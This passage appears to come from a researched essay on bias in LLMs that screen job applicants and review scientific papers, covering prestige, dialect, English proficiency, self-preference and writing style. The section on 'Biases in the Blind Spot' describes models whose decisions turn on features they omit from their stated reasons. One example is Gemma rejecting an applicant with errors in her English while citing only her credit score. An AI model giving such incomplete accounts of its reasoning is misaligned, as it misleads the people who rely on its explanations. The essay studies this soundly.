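The effects Iso and colleagues report are tiny, though. For Llama 3.1, the average difference between Ivy League graduates and graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges was never more than 0.04 points on the ten-point scale, and some differences favoured the historically Black colleges. For GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, nearly all the differences were zero. Individual occupations may have larger gaps, since opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Iso and colleagues also give no separate figures for the lesser-known colleges, which would tell us most about outsiders.

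Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, make that comparison more directly. They asked four small or older LLMs to score candidates for jobs, scholarships, loans and grants from 0 to 10, changing only the name and university. Candidates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology scored 0.30 points higher on average than otherwise identical candidates from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador. Whether the candidate's name was Anglo, Latino or Arabic made no significant difference.

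Even a gap of 0.30 can affect who gets an interview, depending on the cutoff. If the models give whole-number scores, an average difference of 0.30 could mean that three in ten candidates from Guayaquil score one point lower than they would have with an MIT degree. If many of them drop from 8 to 7 and the employer interviews only those who score 8 or higher, they miss out on an interview because of their university's name. With a cutoff of 5, almost nobody would miss out for that reason.

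In a second experiment, the researchers tried to separate prestige from country by adding a prestigious Mexican university, UNAM, and a little-known American one, Framingham State.

| | United States | Latin America |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prestigious university | 7.76 (MIT) | 7.53 (UNAM) |
| Little-known university | 7.47 (Framingham State) | 7.45 (Guayaquil) |

Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache report a prestige effect of 0.19 points and a country effect of 0.13. For hiring alone, the two were about equal, at 0.16 and 0.19. But nearly all of the overall country effect comes from the gap between MIT and UNAM, and MIT is much more famous. Of the two little-known universities, the foreign one scored only 0.02 points lower. So the penalty for a foreign degree may be a penalty for an unfamiliar one, though four universities are too few to be sure.

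Strong evidence elsewhere in the application seemed to reduce the prestige gap. MIT's advantage over Guayaquil was 0.15 points when the candidate had published in *Nature* and 0.53 when the publication was in an obscure journal. The theory of weak evidence predicts this, since a university's name should matter less when the tool has better evidence. But a ceiling on scores could produce the same pattern, because MIT graduates with a *Nature* paper already scored close to 8. Leyva-Vázquez works at the University of Guayaquil and edits the obscure journal, so a replication by other researchers would be valuable.

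Other, less direct evidence points the same way. Ranjan and Gupta, in *Evaluation of LLMs Biases Towards Elite Universities* (2024), found that LLMs heavily associate important technology jobs with a few elite universities. This association could affect scores, but they didn't test whether it does. Basu and Chakraborty, in *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), tested cues of prestige and authority in ten kinds of decision, including hiring. According to Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache's summary, the result shows that these cues matter as much as demographic ones.

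Basu and Chakraborty suggest using the LLM only to extract facts from an application and letting a fixed set of rules make the decision. That would stop a famous name from raising the score. It would also bring back many of the problems of rule-based filters, because an applicant with an unusual career would get credit only for the things the rules cover.

### Missing degrees, career gaps and changes of career

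The university audits compare graduates with other graduates, and there is little evidence on applicants with no degree, such as the self-taught engineer. Keita and colleagues list nine earlier studies of LLMs in hiring. Seven varied names, one varied disability-related entries, and one varied nationality and gender. None varied an employment gap, a missing degree or a change of career. The list is a selection, but it gives an idea of where researchers have focused.

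On employment gaps, *BiasLab* (2026) reports that ten LLMs all leaned towards the view that candidates with gaps perform as well as those without. This is mildly encouraging, but the researchers asked for the models' opinions without showing them any résumés, so a model could give that answer and still score an applicant lower for an eight-month gap. The clearest evidence of a penalty for gaps still comes from the simple filters that Fuller and colleagues described.

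The effect of a career change is just as hard to assess. One of Webster's test résumés describes a graphic design graduate who worked up through call centres to become a team manager at a bank. ChatGPT gave it 66 out of 100 for a senior vice president's job, compared with 92 for a résumé with a conventional finance career. But Webster also deliberately made the applicant underqualified, so the result doesn't show how much the career change affected the score.

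Researchers could run a direct, inexpensive test by making four versions of a self-taught programmer's résumé, with and without a degree and with and without an eight-month gap, while keeping the skills and projects the same. Adding a line to explain the gap would show whether an LLM gives applicants credit for an explanation, which is one of its supposed advantages over a filter. Researchers would still have to compare the results with job performance, at least for the degree.

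Foreign applicants may also face a penalty tied to language. Lippens audited an early version of ChatGPT in *Computer says 'no'* (2023). According to Rozado's summary, ethnic discrimination appeared mainly in jobs that had good conditions or required greater language proficiency. The model may have treated a foreign name as a sign of weaker language skills. If so, it would penalize fluent speakers with foreign names for a weakness they don't have.

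### Disability-related entries

The evidence on disability is more direct but older. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), Glazko and colleagues added disability-related items, such as awards, to a résumé and asked GPT-4 to rank it against the original. The additions lowered the résumé's ranking. This is harder to excuse than a preference for MIT, because an award should either help an applicant or make no difference. Instructing GPT-4 to be fair and inclusive reduced the bias.

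Using human recruiters instead would not reliably protect disabled applicants. Keita and colleagues cite a review of nearly all the correspondence audits published between 2005 and 2020, which found that employers discriminated against disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities. GPT-4 is several generations old, and since racial gaps have changed a great deal between model generations, the penalty for disability may have changed too.

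### Can the models recognise the better applicant?

A tool that ignores names, schools and career gaps might be ignoring most of the résumé. Webster tested eight AI platforms and found that some that seemed unbiased were matching keywords and couldn't properly evaluate applicants. An audit therefore needs to check that the tool responds to differences that should affect the result.

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of résumés in which one applicant is better qualified by design. They collected 186 job descriptions and had an LLM separate the required qualifications from the preferred ones. For each job, they generated a résumé with exactly the required qualifications. They made worse versions by removing one to three required qualifications, and better versions by adding one to three preferred ones. For equal pairs, they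 reworded a résumé without changing its qualifications and added different signals of race and gender to each copy. The models could pick either applicant or abstain.

| Model | Picked the better applicant (one qualification apart) | Picked the better applicant (three apart) | Abstained on equal pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 98% | 99% |
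| GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 86% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 73% | 18% |

The first two columns cover résumés generated by Claude, which were slightly harder for the models than those generated by Gemini. The last column covers software engineering jobs.

The strongest models did well, and newer ones probably do better, since accuracy generally improved with size and release date. The weaker models show why fairness and validity need separate tests. Llama 3.3 70B looks neutral between equally qualified applicants, but it also abstained on many pairs where one applicant was clearly better. Llama 3.1 8B nearly always picked someone, even when the applicants were equally qualified.

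For most models, the great majority of errors were abstentions rather than choices of the worse applicant. Abstaining does little harm if a person then reads both résumés, but the better applicant may still lose if the software breaks the tie by listing order. The models were also, on average, 9 percentage points less accurate on real résumés from an online forum, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

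Castleman and colleagues also compared kinds of qualification. The models picked the better applicant 85% of the time when the two résumés differed in an educational credential, such as a bachelor's degree or a PhD, and 81% of the time when they differed in a soft skill, such as curiosity. This slightly greater reliability on credentials could put applicants who lack them at a disadvantage.

The test doesn't show whether the models overvalue degrees. It counts a degree as a real qualification whenever the job description asks for one, so a model that ranked applicants by degree alone would get every pair right in which only one applicant has the required degree. In each pair, the better applicant has everything the other one has, plus something extra. Outsiders usually have different qualifications from insiders, and the hard choice is between, say, a graduate with two years of experience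 and a self-taught engineer with eight. The test contains no pairs like that, because nobody can say who is better without knowing how both would do the job.

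## Résumé tests that change only the wording

To find out whether a tool penalises an unusual writing style or second-language English, researchers have to keep the applicant's experience fixed and change only how the applicant describes it, which the name and school audits did not do. A tool can fail such a test in two ways. Its scores may be erratic, so that any rewording can move any applicant up or down, or it may consistently mark down one way of writing, which puts the same people at a disadvantage in every application.

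### Erratic scores

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao took 17 occupations from O\*NET, a US database of job requirements. For each occupation, they invented six candidates, two of them qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. Each candidate had five résumés: one in plain bullet points, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled layout that results when software extracts text badly from a file. An automatic check for missing facts and added skills rejected five of the 510 résumés.

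Each model scored the résumés one at a time, and Chen and Xiao compared the scores of candidates for the same job. They defined validity as the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger candidate scored higher. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose result changed when both résumés switched from bullet points to another version. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest validity, 0.781, but its flip rate was still 29.6%. Mistral-7B had a validity of 0.644 and a flip rate of 41.4%. Across the six models, flip rates ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%.

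Flips include ties that become preferences as well as reversals, and some flips correct a mistake. A fifth of the pairs match two equally qualified candidates. Even so, these rates are high for changes that should make no difference.

The study shows that rankings can be unstable when the wording changes, but it can't show whether a model penalizes one style, because both résumés in a pair always switch to the same version. If a model took half a point off every résumé written in paragraphs, both candidates would lose half a point and their order would stay the same. A test for a penalty would have to change only one of the two résumés.

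The models are also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and a current commercial hiring tool would probably be less affected by wording. In Castleman and colleagues' test, the strongest models were far less likely than Llama 3.1 8B to prefer one of two equally qualified applicants whose résumés differed in wording.

### Weak English and informal writing

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for consistent preferences, especially ones that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. In their automated method, one LLM reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect a decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one with more of a given feature and one with less. The model under test then decides on both versions and explains its decisions. If the decisions differ between versions, and lean in one direction more than chance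 would explain, the feature counts as an influence. A further LLM reads the explanations in the cases where the decision changed. The feature counts as hidden if the model gave it as a reason in no more than 30% of them.

They tested seven models this way on three tasks: hiring, loans and university admissions. The hidden penalties for weak English and informal tone appeared in the loan task. Three models approved applications in flawless English 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points more often than versions full of mistakes, and two approved formal applications 3.3 to 4.4 points more often than casual ones. In one pair, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asks to borrow $3,064. Gemma 3 12B approved her when her English was perfect but rejected her when it contained errors, citing her low credit score.

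Arcuschin and colleagues then retested both features in hiring for a software engineering job. Formal tone made no significant difference. English proficiency made a difference of 21.5 points, but it didn't count as a hidden bias because the model openly cited it in 79% of its responses. This result is more worrying for an applicant with weak English, since the effect is several times larger than any in the loan task. An employer who reads the model's explanations would at least notice it.

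Whether the 21.5 points are unfair depends partly on how the résumés conveyed weak English. The editing instructions asked for realistic, professional changes, so some versions may have stated a lower level of English instead of containing mistakes. An employer can reasonably consider that level if the job involves a lot of writing or talking, but rejecting a programmer for leaving out "a" or "the" a few times is much harder to defend.

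The only hidden language effect in hiring was that one model, QwQ-32B, passed applicants 4 points more often when their résumés mentioned fluent Spanish, which the job didn't require. This adds a skill, so it isn't purely a change of wording. In a small follow-up with four other models, Spanish raised the pass rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and +2. None of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. They hint that the models respond more to the ethnic group they associate with Spanish than to bilingualism.

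The languages listed on a résumé can work against an applicant. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) gave 18 LLMs anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models favoured the details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men, and the languages alone were enough to reveal an applicant's ethnicity. Both results are evidence about ethnicity more than outsider status, so they don't show whether listing a first language would help an outsider.

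Interviews give weaker evidence because the content is harder to control. According to *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o scored anonymised transcripts of Indian interviews lower than British ones on all four job-related measures, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on three. But the Indian and British interviewees were different people who gave different answers, so some of the gap may reflect the content of their answers rather than the wording.

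### Dialect

Work on dialect holds the meaning fixed more successfully. Sociolinguists have long played listeners the same message in two dialects and asked them to describe the speaker. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method for LLMs in 2024, using tweets in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammatical rules. According to the summary of this work in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), the models associated the AAVE writers with more negative traits, such as laziness, and neither larger models nor training on human feedback fixed this.

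Those models are now old, but newer ones have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models early this year, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 15 short self-introductions in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about each, such as whether the writer seemed hireable. All 19 models answered yes less often for AAVE. The gap averaged about 30 percentage points and was statistically significant in 14 models. When the question was whether the tone was professional, the gap was 77 points.

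Törnberg found the opposite in a separate experiment with names. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. He attributes this to developers training away the bias that auditors can easily see and leaving the less visible one in place. If so, a vendor's tool could pass a name audit while heavily penalising the way some Black applicants write.

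Fifteen short introductions are weak evidence about hiring, and few people write a résumé in AAVE. The result matters more for chat-based interviews, transcripts of recorded interviews and quickly written messages to a recruiter. Ranking applicants against each other could also make a dialect penalty worse, as it magnified small preferences in the name audits. Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness, and found a larger bias when the models rated both tweets together than when they rated them separately.

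It is unclear whether this is evidence about race or about outsiders. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) asks whether the prejudice comes from racial identity, the dialect's low prestige, or both. Törnberg's names experiment suggests that race isn't the only cause, although training may simply have corrected the response to names. German dialects offer a cleaner comparison because race is an unlikely explanation for prejudice against them. Kondapally and colleagues cite work by Bui and colleagues, who found that LLMs attach more negative traits to some German dialects than to Standard German. So low-prestige language probably carries its own penalty, which would also affect a white applicant with a strong regional dialect.

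### Models that prefer machine-written prose

Applicants who write in standard English may still be at a disadvantage if the LLM reading their résumés favors its own writing. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) collected 2,245 résumés that people had written before LLMs were widely used. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had several LLMs write a replacement from the rest. Each LLM then chose the stronger of two summaries of the same person, its own and the human-written one.

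A model might choose its own summary because it is better written, so Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, vocabulary and how closely the summary matched the rest of the résumé. After that adjustment, the larger models still had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the chance of picking the model's own summary minus the chance of picking the human one, so GPT-4o, at 82%, would pick its own about 91 times in 100. The smallest models had little or no self-preference. Human judges also compared some of the pairs, and the three models checked this way kept choosing their own summaries even where the judges preferred the human one.

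To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Five candidates entered each contest twice, once with a human summary and once with the screening model's own, and the model chose four of the ten. An unbiased model would on average pick two of each. Instead, the versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Read as a ratio, that gives them 2.2 to 2.5 of the four places. (The paper elsewhere uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and on that reading the advantage would be larger.)

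"Self-preference" may be the wrong name for much of this. When the models compared their own summaries with those of another LLM, they no longer consistently favoured their own. DeepSeek-V3 still did, by 12 to 15.5 points, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries, and Llama 3.3 70B showed little preference. A general preference for LLM prose would fit these results about as well as a preference for one's own. If the preference is general, any decent chatbot would help applicants, and they wouldn't need to guess which model the employer uses.

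Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models in a setup closer to a real application. Eleven LLMs wrote cover letters for 50 candidates in each of ten jobs, and nine of those LLMs scored the letters from 1 to 10. When the scorers saw only the letter, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured writer, averaged 0.45 points above the norm, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, the least favoured, averaged 0.53 below it. When the scorers also saw the CV, the most favoured writer's advantage shrank to 0.12. The scorers' preference for their own letters was also small, at most 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had none.

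This suggests that the 82% figure overstates what would happen to a complete application, since Xu and colleagues' models saw only two summaries, usually a few sentences long. But small differences can move people near a cutoff. Pagan and colleagues took the 25 strongest candidates for each job, judged by CV alone, and gave them letters written by Llama-3.1-8B, while the 25 weaker candidates got letters written by DeepSeek V3.2. When the same model wrote everyone's letters, about two of the strong candidates fell out of the top 25, because adding letters to the CVs changed the scores. With the Llama and DeepSeek pairing, the worst they found, about 1.8 more fell out.

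Measurable features of the text explained most of the preference. All nine scorers gave higher scores to letters that closely resembled the job advertisement, and this mattered nearly three times as much as the next feature, readability. An applicant can increase the resemblance by asking whatever tool she uses to follow the advertisement closely.

Pagan and colleagues worry that poorer applicants will be at a disadvantage, because the two free models that run on a laptop produced the least successful letters. But someone without a subscription is more likely to open the free version of a commercial chatbot than to install a model at home. People who write their own applications are probably at a greater disadvantage. Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so the evidence for this is mainly the summaries in Xu and colleagues' study.

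Those people aren't always the ones who look like outsiders. If the engineer has an LLM polish her English, she removes the mistakes and also gains whatever bonus the screening model gives to machine prose. A self-taught native speaker who takes pride in writing his own application gets no such bonus. As more applicants use LLMs, each user gains less of an edge, but the few who don't fall further behind. A recruiter may still reject an LLM-polished application for sounding like AI.

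Employers can reduce the bias with fairly simple changes. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, which cut self-preference from 79% to 30% in Llama 3.3 70B but only from 82% to 61% in GPT-4o. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote worked better, and brought GPT-4o down to 30%. But the two small models can outvote the large one, and small models tend to be worse at recognising the stronger applicant. An employer who adopted the vote would need to check that it didn't lead them to choose weaker applicants.

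### How human employers respond to better writing

Human readers care about wording too. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires*, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) ran an experiment on a large online freelance marketplace in the summer of 2021, before ChatGPT. The platform randomly gave half of 480,948 new jobseekers a tool that underlined errors in their profiles and suggested clearer wording. Those with the tool were 8% more likely to be hired in their first month (margin of error 3% to 13%), a rise from about 3.1% to 3.3%. They hadn't sent more applications or asked for different pay, so the difference must have come from how employers reacted to their profiles.

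Employers gave nearly identical average ratings to workers who had used the tool (8.84 out of 10) and those who hadn't (8.835). If good prose were a sign of ability, the tool should have led employers to hire weaker people and rate their work lower. Van Inwegen and colleagues conclude that clear writing helps employers see what an applicant can do. The experiment might have missed a small drop in quality among the extra hires, but it suggests that human employers had been rejecting capable applicants because of mistakes in their writing.

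That means someone with imperfect English can't rely on human screening to avoid a disadvantage. None of these studies gave the same reworded résumés to both recruiters and LLMs, so they don't show which is harsher. The 8% may also be out of date. A grammar checker corrects a writer's own sentences, but an LLM can replace all of them. Galdin and Silbert found that employers on a similar marketplace gave written proposals less weight after LLMs arrived.

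Writing help didn't close the hiring gap for non-native speakers, either. More than 80% of the jobseekers lived outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and the tool improved their spelling more than that of jobseekers in those four countries. Yet their chance of being hired rose only from 2.6% to 2.9%, while in those four countries it rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. The proportional gains were about the same, so jobseekers in the English-speaking countries remained nearly twice as likely to find work. Time zones, local experience and employers' prejudices, which a grammar checker can't change, could all contribute to that gap.

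## Tests of AI reviewers on scientific papers

An LLM reviewer scoring the engineer's paper has more information than a résumé screener does. It receives a full account of her work, in her own English, with a byline that lists no university. Human reviewers have the same information, and their reactions are the baseline for judging the software.

### How human reviewers respond to English and prestige

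Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of four short abstracts. To make versions in non-standard English, one native Chinese speaker translated each abstract into Chinese and another translated it back. The researchers then edited the results to keep the science unchanged and the English understandable but clearly non-standard, with phrases such as "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars rated the scientific quality of the non-standard versions lower.

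The difference was only just statistically significant. Of the 102 people who responded, 53 rated any abstracts, and a set-up error meant that half the participants saw all four in standard English. The participants who saw two of the abstracts in non-standard English rated those two lower than the other two. Those who saw all four in standard English did not, so the language probably explains the lower ratings, although Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results statistically inconclusive.

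Lepp and Smith (2025) used far more data but did not run an experiment. Their paper, *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed 76,453 reviews of papers submitted between 2018 and 2024 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Papers got lower ratings, less praise for clarity and more criticism of it when more of their authors were at institutions in countries where English is less widely spoken. The gap remained after they adjusted for what reviewers wrote about originality, accuracy and other qualities, though some of it could still reflect real differences between the papers.

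ICLR hides authors' names from reviewers, but several reviewers told Lepp and Smith that they guessed an author's origin from things like missing plurals, and that the guess affected how much they trusted the science. The gap in ratings narrowed only slightly after ChatGPT's release, except for authors in China, whose papers reviewers no longer rated more harshly than others. Some reviewers now treat words such as "delve" as a sign that a non-native speaker has used an LLM. One of them said "It's damned if you do! Damned if you don't!" when she realised that she had previously distrusted the same authors for their grammar.

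In Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025), Lepp suggests that the pace of publishing in computer science encourages reviewers to save time by judging the writing instead of the science. If she is right, language bias should be worst where reviewers have the least time, as at triage.

The human bias towards famous authors can be very large. Huber and colleagues sent 3,300 potential reviewers a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author, and varied which name they could see. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, summarise the results. With only the unknown author's name showing, 65.4% of reviewers recommended rejection. With no name it was 48.2%, and with the laureate's name 22.6%. Double-blind review, which hides authors and reviewers from each other, would have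 removed both the laureate's bonus and his colleague's penalty. One paper with such an extreme contrast probably exaggerates the usual effect, but its direction isn't unusual. Tomkins and colleagues found in 2017 that reviewers who know the authors' identities favour established authors and top institutions, according to Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*

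### Whether LLM reviewers favour prestigious universities

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested an LLM for the same bias. They took ten articles from early 2025 issues of PNAS, a leading American journal covering all the sciences, and gave them invented authors. These authors had 40 different names, which signalled gender and race, and came from Harvard, Stanford, Bridgewater State or California State University, Stanislaus. The last two are public universities in the same states as Harvard and Stanford, and neither appears in national research rankings.

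The model, GPT-4o-mini, did five tasks. As an editor, it gave each paper a quality score from 1 to 100 and decided whether to desk-reject it. As a specialist reviewer, it gave another score, wrote comments and recommended whether to reject. For each task, it assessed every combination of paper, name and university 50 times, plus 500 anonymous versions, for a total of 402,500 responses.

Papers from the two less prestigious universities got lower quality scores in every field. The editor scored them 0.5% lower in the physical sciences, 1.1% lower in the biological sciences and 1.7% lower in the social sciences, and all three differences remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. Averaged over the fields, the editor scored them 1.0% lower and the reviewer 0.6% lower, or no more than one point on the 100-point scale.

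Effects on rejection were smaller and mostly fragile. A less prestigious university raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2%, a barely statistically significant difference. The desk rejection rate hardly changed, staying very close to 10%, most likely because the model rejected the same one of the ten test papers nearly every time and passed the other nine. The experiment therefore had little chance of detecting an effect on desk rejection, the decision that matters most at triage. All ten papers had already passed peer review at a selective journal, and Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to be larger for papers nearer the borderline.

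Having a woman's name instead of a man's was a greater disadvantage, by 1.6 percentage points, for authors at the less prestigious universities than for those at Harvard and Stanford. This was the only effect on rejection that clearly survived correction. Otherwise, the authors' names made very little difference.

Howell and colleagues call the prestige penalty a bias because they assigned different universities to identical papers, so a university's name carried no information about the work. Outside the experiment, an affiliation might be some guide to things a reader can't check, such as how carefully a laboratory collected its data. A better reason to distrust the model is that the associations it has learned about universities may be wrong. When the researchers had a related model write 8,000 CVs for the same invented authors, it described those at Harvard and Stanford as tenured far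 more often, although tenure is more common at less research-intensive institutions.

GPT-4o-mini was released in July 2024 and is now several generations old, so these results can't show how a current LLM reviewer behaves. Audits of more models have mostly found similar results, but many of those models are just as old. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 252 papers from ICLR 2025 and compared the scores each paper received when attributed to eight highly ranked universities and to eight lower-ranked ones. Most comparisons were ties. When the scores differed, all nine models favoured the highly ranked universities more often, but by very different margins. For accepted papers, GPT-4o-mini scored the version from the higher-ranked university higher in 15.3% of comparisons and lower in 6.2%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 1.7% and 1.1%.

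Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. One by Gemini listed the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". An author's publication record had a bigger effect than the university. Depending on the model, authors with 100 papers at top venues outscored authors with none in roughly 20% to 50% of comparisons, and the reverse was rare. That would count heavily against the engineer, but a journal can avoid the problem by not giving the model publication lists.

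Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran a similar test on 330 economics papers, each in 27 versions: one anonymous, six naming different universities and 20 naming different authors. At least three of the four models they tested rated papers higher with an elite university's name than without any names, and three rated them higher with a leading male economist's name.

The main evidence against a prestige effect is *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), which reports that affiliation had no effect on two other models. But both models gave slightly higher average scores to papers with a prestigious author. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 7.44 with a prestigious author and 7.38 with a less prestigious one, and Pixtral-Large averaged 7.13 and 7.08. These gaps are 0.7% to 0.8% of the score, about the same as in *Prestige over merit*. The two studies may therefore disagree only because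 *Prestige over merit* was large enough to distinguish such a small gap from chance.

The bias may reverse in some tasks. *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) asked five models to play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured people from the Global South, especially those from poor countries, while two small models favoured the Global North. But it makes sense to give a paywalled article to whoever has the least access, so this doesn't mean the same models would rate that person's research favourably.

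Human reviewers look far more biased than any of these models, partly because the human experiment used a much starker contrast and a paper that reviewers were quite likely to reject. The gap between the laureate and his co-author was 43 percentage points, compared with half a point between GPT-4o-mini's two groups of universities. A fair comparison would give people and LLMs the same papers with the same affiliations, which none of these studies did.

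### What hiding the author's identity can fix

A journal can remove most of the prestige effect by deleting names and affiliations before the model reads the paper. It loses little by doing so, since the models in the economics study still gave higher scores to papers from higher-ranked journals when the texts were anonymous.

In Howell and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini could identify who had really written six of the ten papers, because preprints and press coverage had entered its training data. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could, and a journal can hardly do that to every submission. This casts doubt on their argument that anonymity is easier to guarantee for software than for people because a model works only from the text it is given. The authors a model recognises are presumably the well-known ones, so imperfect anonymity still favours insiders.

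Anonymity helps outsiders indirectly, by removing the larger advantage of authors at prestigious universities. Revealing an author's identity lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 points, while a less prestigious university raised it by only 0.5. By these estimates, an author from Bridgewater State did slightly better with her name on the paper than without it, but an author at Harvard gained more. Anonymity therefore helps her when they compete for limited space in a journal.

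An author's English and choice of subject remain visible after names are removed. Barkhordar and colleagues used an LLM to look for unfair comments in 15,645 reviews from conferences on language technology. Comments biased by the language under study were substantially more common in reviews of papers on languages other than English than in reviews of papers on English alone, and they were more often unfair criticism than unearned praise. One reviewer wanted a study of Korean to cover Japanese as well, although its authors had claimed nothing about other languages. Researchers who study their own language will face this bias more often if that language isn't English, whether or not the reviewer knows who they are.

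### Second-language style and confident style

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested how LLM reviewers respond to writing style. They took 504 anonymous papers from ICLR 2026, half accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four styles without changing the science. The first two versions imitated native and non-native academic English. In one sentence, for example, the native version uses "is no straightforward matter" where the non-native version uses "is difficult". Of the other two versions, one was confident, with words like "clearly", and the other was cautious, with words like "appears" and "may".

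Six LLM reviewers then scored each version separately, from 1 to 10. In the table, a ratio of 2 means that a model scored the first style higher than the second twice as often as the reverse. The last two columns give the share of papers for which only one of the two versions scored high enough for acceptance.

| LLM reviewer | Native to non-native ratio | Confident to cautious ratio | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
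| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 7.0 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.0 | 1.3 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 1.1 | 3.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 19.6% | 7.9% |

None of the six models had a significant preference between native and non-native style, but all significantly preferred confident wording to cautious wording. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, this difference in wording changed the verdict on nearly a quarter of the papers, usually in favour of the confident version. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed their verdicts, but only because they scored almost everything above the threshold.

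Four of the six models gave native-style papers higher marks for clarity, which is reasonable, and their other marks hardly changed. Confident wording raised the marks for soundness, significance and evidence in all six models, although those marks are supposed to reflect the research itself.

Most of this is a penalty for caution rather than a reward for confidence. All six models scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions above them. The cautious versions also contained far more hedges (words such as "may" and "suggests") than normal, at 13.6 per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals. An ordinary careful author would therefore probably face a smaller penalty than the table shows. Some of the penalty may be fair. In one sample passage, "while preserving" became "while seeking to preserve", which is a weaker claim.

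The models may have shown no preference for native style simply because the two versions were too similar for them to distinguish. To check this, the researchers told the reviewers to put substantial weight on linguistic style and repeated the test on 126 papers. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The ratio was 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. These three could evidently distinguish the styles, so their original results are informative. Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 showed no significant preference even with the new instructions, so their original results are much less informative.

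This result is encouraging for fluent second-language writers with a limited vocabulary, but it doesn't cover people whose English is weak. The instructions prohibited grammatical errors, and about two-thirds of the sentences in the non-native versions were identical to the originals. An LLM wrote both versions, so the test can't show how the models treat prose that a second-language author wrote alone. A paper with missing articles and wrong tenses, like the abstracts that Politzer-Ahles and colleagues gave to human reviewers, might do much worse, as less proficient applicants did in the hiring test by Arcuschin and colleagues.

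### Whether the penalty for caution falls on second-language writers

Careful authors of any background are the most likely to lose from a preference for confidence. It would penalise second-language writers indirectly if they hedged more than native speakers, but there is little reason to think they do. In the rewritten papers, the native versions had more hedges, 2.3 per 1,000 words against 1.5. This difference isn't evidence about real authors, because Claude was instructed to use a wider range of hedging expressions in the native versions. The instructions drew on a 1997 study by Hyland and Milton, which found that native and second-language writers differ in the range and precision of the language they use to express certainty. That finding concerns how writers hedge more than how often. If second-language writers do hedge less, a preference for confidence would help them.

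According to the summary in *Style over Substance?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found that in many fields text length and complexity were more strongly associated with ChatGPT's evaluations of research than with experts' evaluations. If ChatGPT gives higher scores to longer and more complex texts, an author who writes short, plain sentences in her second language would be better off with a human expert. But the study compared different papers, and the longer ones may contain more research.

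### Recognising good work by outsiders

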